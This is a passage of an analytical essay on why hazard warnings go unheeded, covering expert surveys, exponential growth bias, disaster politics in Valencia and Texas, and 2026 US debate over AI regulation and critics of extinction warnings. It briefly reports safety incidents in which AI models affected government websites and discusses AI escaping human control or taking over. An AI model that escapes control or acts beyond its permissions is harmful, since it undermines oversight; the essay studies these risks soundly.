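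The survey is good evidence against the claim that companies invented the fear. It does not quite establish that outsiders are "just as concerned", because that would require comparing their answers with company employees' answers. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Academics can also benefit from alarm about AI, which can bring attention and funding to their field, although they have much less at stake than a company preparing to sell shares.

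Whether the survey is evidence that the danger is *real* depends on how independently the researchers reached their opinions. Financial independence from the companies is not enough, because people who read the same papers and hear the same arguments can make the same mistake. Suppose that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* experts is then only as precise as the average of

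*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

fully independent ones. With 1,580 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the result is about five. The 0.2 is only an illustration, but even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of a large sample.

The correlation is probably not zero. The 2013 discussion that Alexander cites as proof of Amodei's sincerity was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years from outside the industry. A future company head and an outside critic were therefore exchanging arguments long before either warned a mass audience. Shared arguments may still be good, and AI researchers are better placed than most people to find technical flaws in them. But building AI systems gives them no practice at predicting catastrophes, so their competence on this question is less certain than their honesty.

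### Trust and support for slowing AI

In hazard research, people who distrust the sender usually do less of what the sender asks. With AI, distrust may have the opposite effect. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from the summer of 2023. They measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, and then estimated how each kind of trust related to it, holding the other kinds and demographic differences constant. The figures show the change in support, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of trust:

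| Kind of trust | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| In government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| In AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| In AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 |

People who trusted the companies *less* wanted more restriction. A person who thinks a company puts profit before safety has a reason to want limits on it. A flood forecaster whom nobody trusts loses most of their influence, but distrust of an AI company can strengthen the case for slowing it down, even when the company makes that case itself.

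Perceived risk was a stronger predictor than any kind of trust. When Bullock and colleagues added it to the analysis, the links with trust weakened, and trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans. Part of the effect of trust may therefore come from how dangerous people think AI is.

People who trusted one institution tended to trust others, so those who trusted the government often trusted AI companies too. Before the researchers separated these attitudes, people who said they trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI. The positive figure for government describes people who trust it more than their trust in companies would predict. The survey took place three years before the warnings of 2026, and it cannot show whether trust shapes opinions about regulation or the reverse.

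### Which senders people might believe

People could see independent evaluators, who test AI systems but don't sell them, as both competent and honest. The high trust in scientists during hazards and during Italy's lockdown makes this plausible. So does the 86 percent support for independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll, although people who want companies to face outside tests may not believe the testers' warnings. Evaluators may also look less independent if they need a company's money or permission to test its systems.

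Government institutes have a harder task in the United States. In the 2023 survey, Americans rated their trust in governments on AI at 3.09 on a seven-point scale, slightly below the 3.42 they gave companies. The Covid-19 findings suggest that a technical agency could earn more trust than the politicians above it. Nicholas and colleagues also cite a US study in which people who thought the federal emergency agency was capable were more willing to take precautions against tornadoes. That agency deals with disasters people have seen, so its reputation may not carry over to a new institute that warns about AI.

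People who make sacrifices to warn others can best answer the accusation that their warnings are marketing. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Someone who did not believe the warning would be much less likely to make such a sacrifice, although fame or a new career might make up for part of it. The sacrifice is evidence of honesty but not of good judgement, since people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

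It is hard to tell how much these resignations persuaded the public, because Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay both appeared in the week before the Politico poll and its results reflect both. Researchers could separate the two influences by giving randomly assigned groups the same warning under different names: a company head, an employee who resigned, a university scientist, a government institute, or no name at all. They would need to ask each group how competent and honest the sender seemed, how likely the danger was, and what they wanted done. If the answers about danger barely changed with the name, the source would matter less for AI than it does for hurricanes.

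## The view that people underestimate how fast a hazard grows

A family can believe a warning and still act too late because they expect the danger to rise steadily when it is doubling. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each period, as the number of new cases in an epidemic does when every patient infects two more people. People tend to underestimate this kind of growth, an error that psychologists call exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who define it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", which means treating a curve that bends upwards as a straight line.

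### From 100 cases to 3,200

Suppose cases of a disease rise from 50 to 100 in three days. Someone who adds 50 every three days will expect 350 cases after 15 more days. If cases keep doubling every three days, there will be 3,200. In the table, every case is a patient who stays in hospital, and the region has 3,200 beds.

| Days from now | Cases if 50 are added every three days | Cases if they double every three days | Beds full if cases double |
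|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 3% |
| 3 | 150 | 200 | 6% |
| 6 | 200 | 400 | 13% |
| 9 | 250 | 800 | 25% |
| 12 | 300 | 1,600 | 50% |
| 15 | 350 | 3,200 | 100% |

A resident who visits the hospital on day 6 will find seven of every eight beds empty. She can truthfully tell her neighbours that the hospital is coping, but that is almost no guide to day 15, because more than half of the increase in occupied beds comes in the last three days.

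People also get little early evidence that they have misjudged the growth. On day 3 the two forecasts differ by only 50 cases, which slow reporting could easily hide. By the time the gap is obvious, it may be too late to act. If restrictions take *L* days to stop the rise and cases double every *D* days, officials must impose them before the number of patients passes

capacity / 2^(*L*/*D*).

If restrictions take nine days to work, and the number of patients grows eightfold in that time, officials would have to close schools and shops by the time the hospital had 400 patients. Seven-eighths of its 3,200 beds would still be empty.

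### Guessing the next number

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known early experiments in 1975. They showed people a short rising series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate the figure five steps later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In one experiment, 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

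Wagenaar and Timmers report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that people behaved as if they knew the figures were multiplying but used less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used exactly a fifth would expect each figure to be 22 percent larger than the last and would guess about 400. The true increase is 172 percent.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that extra data did not help people estimate growth. They showed 128 psychology students the same growth curves as series of three, five or seven numbers, and the students who saw more numbers made lower estimates, possibly because the gaps between neighbouring numbers looked smaller. Growth may therefore be no easier to see when a health agency publishes case counts daily instead of weekly.

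Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objects that no continuation of a series is "correct" unless participants know the rule that produced it. A series that has multiplied five times might do anything next. Gideon Keren avoided this problem in a 1983 experiment by stating the rule. He told Canadian participants that an item had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in successive years, that inflation had been 70 percent a year, and that it would stay there. They had to give the price 13 years later, which is

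$3.00 × 1.7¹³ ≈ $2,971.

The median guess was $20.70. Adding the last year's rise of $1.24 thirteen times gives about $19, so the typical participant did little better than a straight-line projection. Israelis, who had recently lived through high inflation, guessed higher, but still too low. Experience of rapid growth therefore seems to reduce the bias without removing it.

Knowing about the bias also does little to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80 percent of the participants who estimated case numbers expected other people to guess too low, but they still guessed too low themselves.

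### Correcting the error during Covid-19

Researchers studied this bias during Covid-19, while people were living through exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports that when people were told cases were growing by 26 percent a day, 90 percent of them underestimated how many cases there would be. The median guess was 15,000, and the correct answer was about 999,000. Fewer people underestimated when they were told the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate.

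These experiments do not show that the bias affects what people want done about a hazard. Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested whether it does in three online studies of Americans in late March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020).

In the first study, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, underestimating the growth by 45.7 percent on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. They also gave higher figures for the early days, so their error did not come simply from assuming that the virus was rare.

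In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget that the spread speeds up. These participants estimated the real curve more closely and supported social distancing more than the others did. However, the news that cases were doubling so quickly may itself have raised their support.

The third study is better evidence because all participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time. They then estimated the number of cases 15 days later, but one group first estimated it for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. That group's final estimates were 173 percent higher, and its members supported distancing and a lockdown more. If the extra steps had made no difference, a gap in support that large would occur by chance in only about 2 of 100 studies. A real effect is therefore likely, but it may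 have been small, and participants reported opinions, not behaviour.

The benefit of working in steps is surprising because Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that extrapolating one year at a time did not help. Steps probably helped in the Covid-19 study because each one matched the stated doubling time, so participants only had to double a number. In the older experiments, participants had to work out the growth rate first, and most of them got it wrong.

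Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with German politics students in November 2020. Students who worked in steps gave estimates 142 percent higher and were more supportive of limits on social contact. Their support for closing restaurants, requiring masks and moving some teaching online did not rise significantly, but with only 124 students, the study could have missed modest effects. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10 to 15 percent of the American participants answered carelessly, which would have pushed the estimates up. The bias is well established, but the evidence that correcting it changes opinions about policy is weaker.

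### Has AI moved faster than people expected?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, suggest that AI may be another case where people fail to understand exponential growth, and warn that society and policymakers risk underestimating how quickly AI will change things. They argue by analogy, and nobody appears to have measured exponential growth bias for AI directly by telling people how fast an AI capability has been doubling, asking them to predict its level in two years, and checking whether those who guess lowest also worry least.

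The closest evidence from the public is a March 2026 poll in which Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 US adults how the pace of AI development compared with what they had expected. Fifty-one percent said it was faster, 38 percent said about as fast, and 8 percent said not as fast. People who had expected steady progress would say it was faster if progress then accelerated. But so would people who had never thought about AI until it appeared on their phones, and the pollsters didn't ask what anyone had expected.

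The poll also gives mixed evidence on whether surprise goes with concern. Women were more likely than men to say AI had moved faster than expected (56 percent to 45) and to be very concerned about it (44 percent to 32). But independents were about as likely as Republicans to be surprised (50 percent to 51) and more likely to be very concerned (42 percent to 28).

In forecasting contests in 2021 and 2023, specialists underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two standard tests, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). The tests were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In the 2021 contest, forecasters expected the best model to score about 13 percent on MATH by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50 percent. Leading models have since nearly solved both tests.

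Informed people underestimated AI in these forecasts, but their errors are not clear examples of exponential growth bias. A test score cannot keep doubling, because it cannot pass 100 percent. The forecasters may also have misjudged how much companies would spend, or failed to foresee a new technique.

Longer-range forecasts have mostly moved in the same direction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026, according to O'Neill and colleagues. If forecasters weigh the evidence well, the direction of their revisions should be unpredictable, so a 30-year shift in one direction suggests they had been underestimating progress. The shift could also reflect a single large surprise, such as the chatbots of late 2022.

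Surveys of AI researchers are less consistent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers gave machines an even chance of matching people at most work by 2062 in a 2016 survey, but not until 2076 in a 2019 survey. In a 2023 survey that asked about machines outperforming people at every task, the even-chance date was 2047.

Researchers accept that AI progress could accelerate sharply. The surveys asked whether, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that since 2016 a majority have thought this at least about as likely as not. Keren's participants also knew that prices were rising by 70 percent a year, so people can accept that growth is exponential and still misjudge where it leads.

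### Growth that levels off

Expecting a slowdown is often sensible. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, point out that populations, tumours and new technologies tend to grow quickly at first and then level off as they run short of resources. The standard model of this pattern is logistic growth, in which a quantity *N* with a ceiling *K* increases at the rate

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

While *N* is only 3 percent of *K*, it grows at 97 percent of the exponential rate, so no one can tell from early figures whether there is a ceiling or where it lies.

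Harvey and Reimers cite two large forecasting competitions, with 1,001 and 3,003 real data series, in which statistical forecasts improved when trends were projected to weaken. In their own experiments, people underestimated steep upward trends but overestimated shallow or already slowing ones. Failing to adjust far enough from the last figure cannot alone explain both errors. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have learned how fast things usually grow and move their forecasts towards that rate.

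In a Covid-19 experiment, Jäckle and Ettensperger asked students to estimate US infections on 9 April 2020, given that there were 25,000 on 22 March and 50,000 three days later. Continued doubling gives 1.6 million, the "correct" answer, while adding 25,000 every three days gives 175,000, the "biased" one. The United States had confirmed fewer than half a million cases by that date, so the "correct" answer was more than three times the confirmed number and the "biased" one less than half of it. Growth slowed partly because people had stayed at home, so those who expected a slowdown were right partly because others had acted on the warning.

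However, a slowdown prevents harm only if it comes early enough. An epidemic may level off only after it has filled every hospital. Similarly, AI progress could level off before or after systems become dangerous. Doubling a capability also does not necessarily double the danger.

Jones's objection also carries more weight for AI than for a virus. Epidemiologists know why infections multiply, but no comparable law determines how AI improves. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue from data on the length of tasks AI can complete that growth has begun to slow. However, METR, the organisation that collects the data, reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* calls repeated underestimates of AI progress "exponential blindness", and gives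 a preprint that doubted METR's trend as an example. But someone who expects a different curve after looking at the data may be wrong without being biased. The term fits better when someone accepts that a quantity will keep doubling and then gets the result wrong.

### People who already think AI is moving too fast

People can think AI is developing too fast and still underestimate how fast it will improve. In September 2026, 64 percent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, which is a judgement about what is desirable rather than a forecast. A truck driver may think so because he expects to lose his job, and still assume that AI will improve by about as much next year as it did this year.

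The first Covid-19 study shows that people can overestimate how far a hazard has spread while underestimating how fast it is growing. If people see AI the same way, exponential growth bias could help explain why so many Americans were worried about it but so few treated it as urgent. They would see a real danger but think there was plenty of time to deal with it. Other plausible explanations for their low ranking of AI include food prices and a war, and pollsters did not ask how much more capable people expected AI to be in a year or two.

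## The view that officials understand the warning but have little reason to act

On the incentive view, officials often understand a warning but expect to gain little by acting on it. A governor may trust the forecasters and know how fast a river can rise, and still leave a levee unrepaired. The repair costs money now, and if it works, voters see nothing happen, perhaps years after the governor has left office.

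### What American voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, in which Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in almost every US county at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. For each county, they totaled each kind of spending and the damage from natural disasters over the three years before an election.

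Some counties always favour one party or suffer more floods, so the analysis compared each county's vote with its own vote in other elections and removed the national swing. If voters value preparedness, the president's party should do better than usual in a county that has just received more of it.

Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

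Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris. They also didn't reward preparedness projects, even those that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over which president to credit is probably not the main reason preparedness won no votes.

The missing reward matters because preparedness was a bargain. On Healy and Malhotra's estimate, spending 1 percent more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so each extra dollar saved

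(0.00105 × $47.0 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37.

A flood wall keeps preventing damage in later cycles, though it wears out and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. With 4 percent interest and 6 percent depreciation a year, the total saving is about $15.

Other writers often repeat the $15 figure without mentioning its uncertainty. The standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the saving in the first cycle alone. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that governments probably build the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less than the average one. Preparedness still saves more than it costs across that range, but the exact return is too uncertain to rely on.

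### Indifference, distrust or ignorance

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, argue that fully rational voters could behave in the way that Healy and Malhotra call myopic. In Gailmard and Patty's mathematical model, only politicians know their own motives. Voters re-elect incumbents at very high rates despite being certain that those incumbents spend too little on prevention. This happens because voters cannot easily check whether an expensive levee is necessary or a favour to a contractor.

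Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a quarter of politicians are corrupt and propose a levee 90 percent of the time, while honest ones propose it only when engineers say it is needed, 20 percent of the time. The chance that a politician who proposes a levee is corrupt is then

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 60 percent.

A sensible voter might therefore want the levee but vote against the politician who proposes it. If honest politicians notice this and propose levees only 5 percent of the time, the figure rises to 86 percent. Relief arouses less suspicion because a family can see the cheque.

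Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that the public undervalues prevention. In their national surveys, a large majority wanted more spending on it even if that meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes, and respondents rewarded candidates more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on prevention were also just as likely to pass as other measures.

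The survey participants were not a random sample. They were also told what each imaginary candidate had spent, which real voters seldom know, and this difference may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Between 1988 and 2004, preparedness spending apart from firefighting grants never exceeded $1.59 per person in the three years before an election, so people could strongly favour prevention without ever noticing the spending.

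Officials may contribute to this ignorance. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise a new floodgate, and voters who never hear about it cannot reward the legislator for it.

If ignorance is the problem, publicity should help. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. The change in the Democratic vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. Publicity would do less for voters who suspect corruption, who would need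 independent engineers or auditors they trust.

### Who pays for a false alarm

An official who orders an evacuation takes a personal risk. If the storm turns away, thousands of people know who cost them a day's wages, but even when an evacuation saves lives, nobody can identify the people who would have died without it.

In 1976 US health officials feared that a swine flu virus found at an army base would cause a pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disorder. David Sencer, who had urged the programme as head of the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job.

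Suppose an official cares only about blame. A false alarm brings blame *F*, silence before a disaster brings blame *D*, and the hazard arrives with probability *p*. Silence is the greater risk to the official when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means the official will warn only if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

If silence would bring nine times as much blame as a false alarm, an official trying to minimize blame warns whenever the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. If forecasters and mayors would absorb two-thirds of the blame for silence, the threshold rises to 25 percent, although the danger to the public is the same. Trying to minimize blame can also produce too many warnings, since an official who fears prison for staying silent may send an alert at the first sign of rain.

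### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024, a storm caused floods that killed about 230 people in the province of Valencia, Spain. The regional government was responsible for sending alerts to phones.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 7:30 a.m. | Spain's weather agency issues a red warning, its highest level |
| About 1 p.m. | Carlos Mazón, the regional president, says he expects the storm to ease by 6 p.m. |
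| 5 p.m. | The regional emergency committee meets without Mazón, who is at a restaurant |
| 6:43 p.m. | The national river authority reports a huge flow in the Poyo ravine |
| 8:11 p.m. | The regional government sends an alert to phones |
| 8:28 p.m. | Mazón reaches the emergency centre |

By 8:11 p.m. water had already flooded several towns. The alert told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to leave garages and ground floors, where many died.

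Other institutions had acted on the same forecasts. The University of Valencia had cancelled classes the day before, and the provincial government sent its staff home in the early afternoon. Some officials therefore found the red warning convincing enough to act on, though cancelling classes is a much smaller decision than telling a whole province to take shelter.

The regional government's main defence is that the river authority sent no warning about the ravine between 4:13 and 6:43 p.m., while the committee was worrying about a dam on another river. This may explain the delay during much of the afternoon, but not the 88 minutes between the river authority's next message and the alert. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, later told a television interviewer that she had learned of the phone alert system only that evening, then corrected herself and said she had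 known about it.

The official inquiries have not produced an agreed account. The examining judge wrote in 2025 that the damage to property was unavoidable but the deaths were not. Marco (2026) reports in *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* that her investigation has contradicted Mazón's version of events. Barrionuevo (2026) reports in *Mazón vuelve a lavarse las manos con la DANA* that Mazón told the judge he had not held back the alert and had no direct responsibility for the emergency, and pointed instead to Pradas. Mazón also denied that the late alert had affected the number of deaths.

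Politicians mostly divided along party lines. The regional parliament approved a report that cleared the regional government and blamed the national one (Qué!, *PP y Vox aprueban en las Cortes Valencianas un dictamen*, 2026). Inquiries in both houses of the national parliament reached no conclusions before its term ended (Pellicer Terol, *Meses de trabajo sobre la DANA en el Congreso y el Senado*, 2026). Vicente Mompó, the head of the provincial government, had told the lower-house inquiry that the handling of the flood was evidently "un desastre" (García Melero, *Mompó en la comisión por la dana en el Congreso*, 2026). The mayor of Valencia city told the same inquiry that the municipal plan had failed (RTVE, *Catalá dice en el Congreso que el día de la dana*, 2026).

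Misperception and broken procedure explain the delay better than incentives do. The committee was watching the wrong river, and it was slow to use the alert system even after it learned about the right one. No public evidence establishes that anyone in Valencia delayed the alert for fear of a false alarm, though such fear may have played a part, because critics had attacked forecasters a year earlier when a similar phone alert went out in Madrid and much of the city escaped the storm. Incentives more plausibly explain earlier decisions, such as the national government's failure to build flood works long planned for the ravine.

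Two years later the region faced another severe storm. Its government sent six phone alerts and held four emergency meetings, starting two days before the floods, according to *La gestión de la DANA Adam subraya aun más las mentiras* (2026), an article in the left-leaning newspaper El Plural. Four people died. The comparison shows that the same government could warn early, but it doesn't show why it did so this time. The 2024 disaster had made it obvious that staying silent was politically harmful, but it had also taught officials how to use the system, and the two storms were not equally severe.

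### Kerr County, July 2025

In Texas, the forecasters warned people before local officials did. The National Weather Service issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July and sent its first phone alert at 1:14 the next morning. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked the sheriff's dispatcher to send residents an alert through the county's own system. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. The first county alert went out about an hour later, and some people didn't receive one until after 10 a.m.

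Three county leaders told state legislators at a hearing on 31 July why they had been absent. The emergency coordinator, who had been ill and had missed two planning calls with state officials, was asleep. The county's chief executive was at a lake outside the county. The sheriff was asleep until his staff woke him at about 4:20 a.m.

Incentives explain little about that night, since no official stood to gain by letting people sleep. The county's dispatcher could not act alone, and the county had no reliable way to wake someone with authority. People had not forgotten the danger either, because a flood on the same river in 1987 had killed ten teenagers leaving a camp.

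The incentive view better explains why the county had no sirens. When commissioners discussed a flood warning system in 2016, one called the idea "a little extravagant". The county then sought about $1 million for a system, and the state turned it down twice, the second time giving priority to counties damaged by Hurricane Harvey. In 2021 the county received about $10 million in federal pandemic money and spent much of it on radios and pay. Two months after the 2025 flood, Texas passed laws requiring sirens in flood-prone areas and tightening safety rules for camps.

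### Washington, September to December 2026

The heads of the largest AI companies asked for government limits in September 2026. Rahm Emanuel, who had been Barack Obama's chief of staff, said he had never before known an industry or chief executive to ask for regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Stanciuc and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describe several bills that members of Congress had introduced or were about to introduce:

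| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up a federal programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" and let the government order shutdowns |
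| Kennedy (Republican) | Require developers to build in a way to shut systems down |
| Sanders (independent) | Ban artificial superintelligence |

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the bills in the table was law by early December. Fewer than one bill in twenty becomes law in a typical Congress, so that outcome alone is weak evidence of what members believed, and their stated reasons are more informative.

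President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated. Other officials accepted that AI needed attention but put other business first. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill but doubted it would gain traction "with everything going on right now". His deputy, John Barrasso, cited a tight timetable and other priorities. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to start by regulating itself.

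Officials' public statements don't always reflect what they believe. A Republican who privately fears AI may not want to contradict the president, and a Democrat with little interest in AI may see it as a useful political issue. Tillis was not seeking re-election, so he had less to lose by disagreeing with Trump, but a single senator's case is weak evidence.

**China.** Johnson argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. A person can believe AI is extremely dangerous and still make this argument if they think China would continue alone. The argument applies more to a ban than to most of the bills in the table, which would require tests, disclosure or a means of shutdown. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had also called for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Such an agreement would answer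 the objection if both governments could verify compliance.

Some officials and commentators suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Dario Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb costs that start-ups can't, VandeHei and Allen report. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason they wanted to slow down. Officials here resemble the voters in Gailmard and Patty's model, who can't tell a public benefit from a private one. Some bills partly address Sacks's concern. The FRONTIER Act, the Obernolte and Trahan bill, would base requirements on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national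 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes lawmakers' complaints that company heads alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "panic-inducing commentary". Administration officials were angry that Amodei had attended a White House meeting in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and says it did so once its reviews were complete. It is reasonable to doubt the company's candour because of the delay, but the incidents are evidence for its warning that models can be hard to control.

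### How well incentives explain Washington

Senator Mark Warner expressed the incentive view when he told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). According to the same article, Congress and the White House acted quickly during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. In both cases the damage had already begun, which supports Warner's claim.

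Politicians might expect some reward for acting, because large majorities told pollsters that they wanted safety standards and slower AI development. But far fewer voters ranked AI among their most important issues, and neither party had a clear advantage on it. Some Democrats still saw an electoral opportunity. Senator Chris Murphy told Curi that his party should campaign on AI's effects on jobs and children, and on the industry's data centres and political money. Voters can see these harms more easily than a future loss of control.

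Another explanation is that Congress has trouble acting on anything. Senator Rick Scott asked why anyone expected Congress to deal with AI when it had not passed a budget. Congress fails to act on many issues that voters care about, so some of the delay on AI probably had nothing to do with how members judged the danger.

Surveys could show whether officials disbelieve the warnings or give them low priority, but the available ones provide little evidence about Congress in 2026. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023. A majority supported government oversight of AI, and Republican support grew between the two surveys, after ChatGPT appeared. Many respondents felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests that officials lack knowledge as well as incentive. Researchers could anonymously survey congressional staff about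 how likely they think a catastrophe is, where AI ranks among their priorities, and what they believe voters want.

Some governments have acted before a disaster of their own. The European Union and California have passed laws covering catastrophic risks from AI. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, with 64 percent in favour. Experts had warned about the levees for some time, but Healy and Malhotra credit Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before, with drawing attention to the danger.

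That kind of attention may not last. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The later question allowed one answer instead of two, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

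## The view that the discount is deserved

Poor memory, past false alarms, distrust, misjudged growth and weak incentives could each lead people to neglect a sound warning. But people may also discount a warning because the evidence for it is poor, in which case they are right to. Several critics think warnings about AI catastrophe deserve to be discounted for this reason.

Not all of these critics support the AI industry. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed version of the argument, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the statement on extinction two months later, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). The science writer Philip Ball and the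 freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones added their criticisms in October 2026. Jones wrote for Pull the Plug, a British campaign group that wants more public control over AI.

Narayanan, Kapoor, Marcus and Jones all accept that AI can do serious harm, but they give much less weight to the claim that it will escape human control and kill everyone.

### The argument in four steps

No single critic relies equally on every step, but their combined case is:

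1. Nobody has explained how an advanced AI system would kill everyone.
2. No comparable event has ever happened, so nobody can calculate how likely one is.
3. People have raised the alarm repeatedly, and the catastrophe has not come.
4. The precautions that some senders want would do harm of their own.

The critics conclude that the public and officials should give these warnings less weight than their senders ask for.

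**Some critics say the warnings lack a mechanism.** Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would kill every human. He says he has never seen anyone do this "with nuance and sophistication". He thinks the best attempt is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of extinction weak. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale*, questions an earlier step, the creation of superintelligence. He argues that nobody knows how to build it, and that futurists have been promising since the 1960s that AI will get there by improving itself.

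A common reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. This is a fair answer to the claim that people would stay in control, but a weaker one to Marcus, because an army can lose a war without every soldier dying. The lack of a mechanism is therefore a stronger objection to predictions of extinction than to predictions of loss of control.

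The claim that AI self-improvement is a fantasy has also become harder to defend. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) wrote that there was no evidence of it. A month later, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration (summarised in Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). This does not establish that progress will run away, but AI speeding up its own development is the first part of the mechanism that Jones and Newport dismiss.

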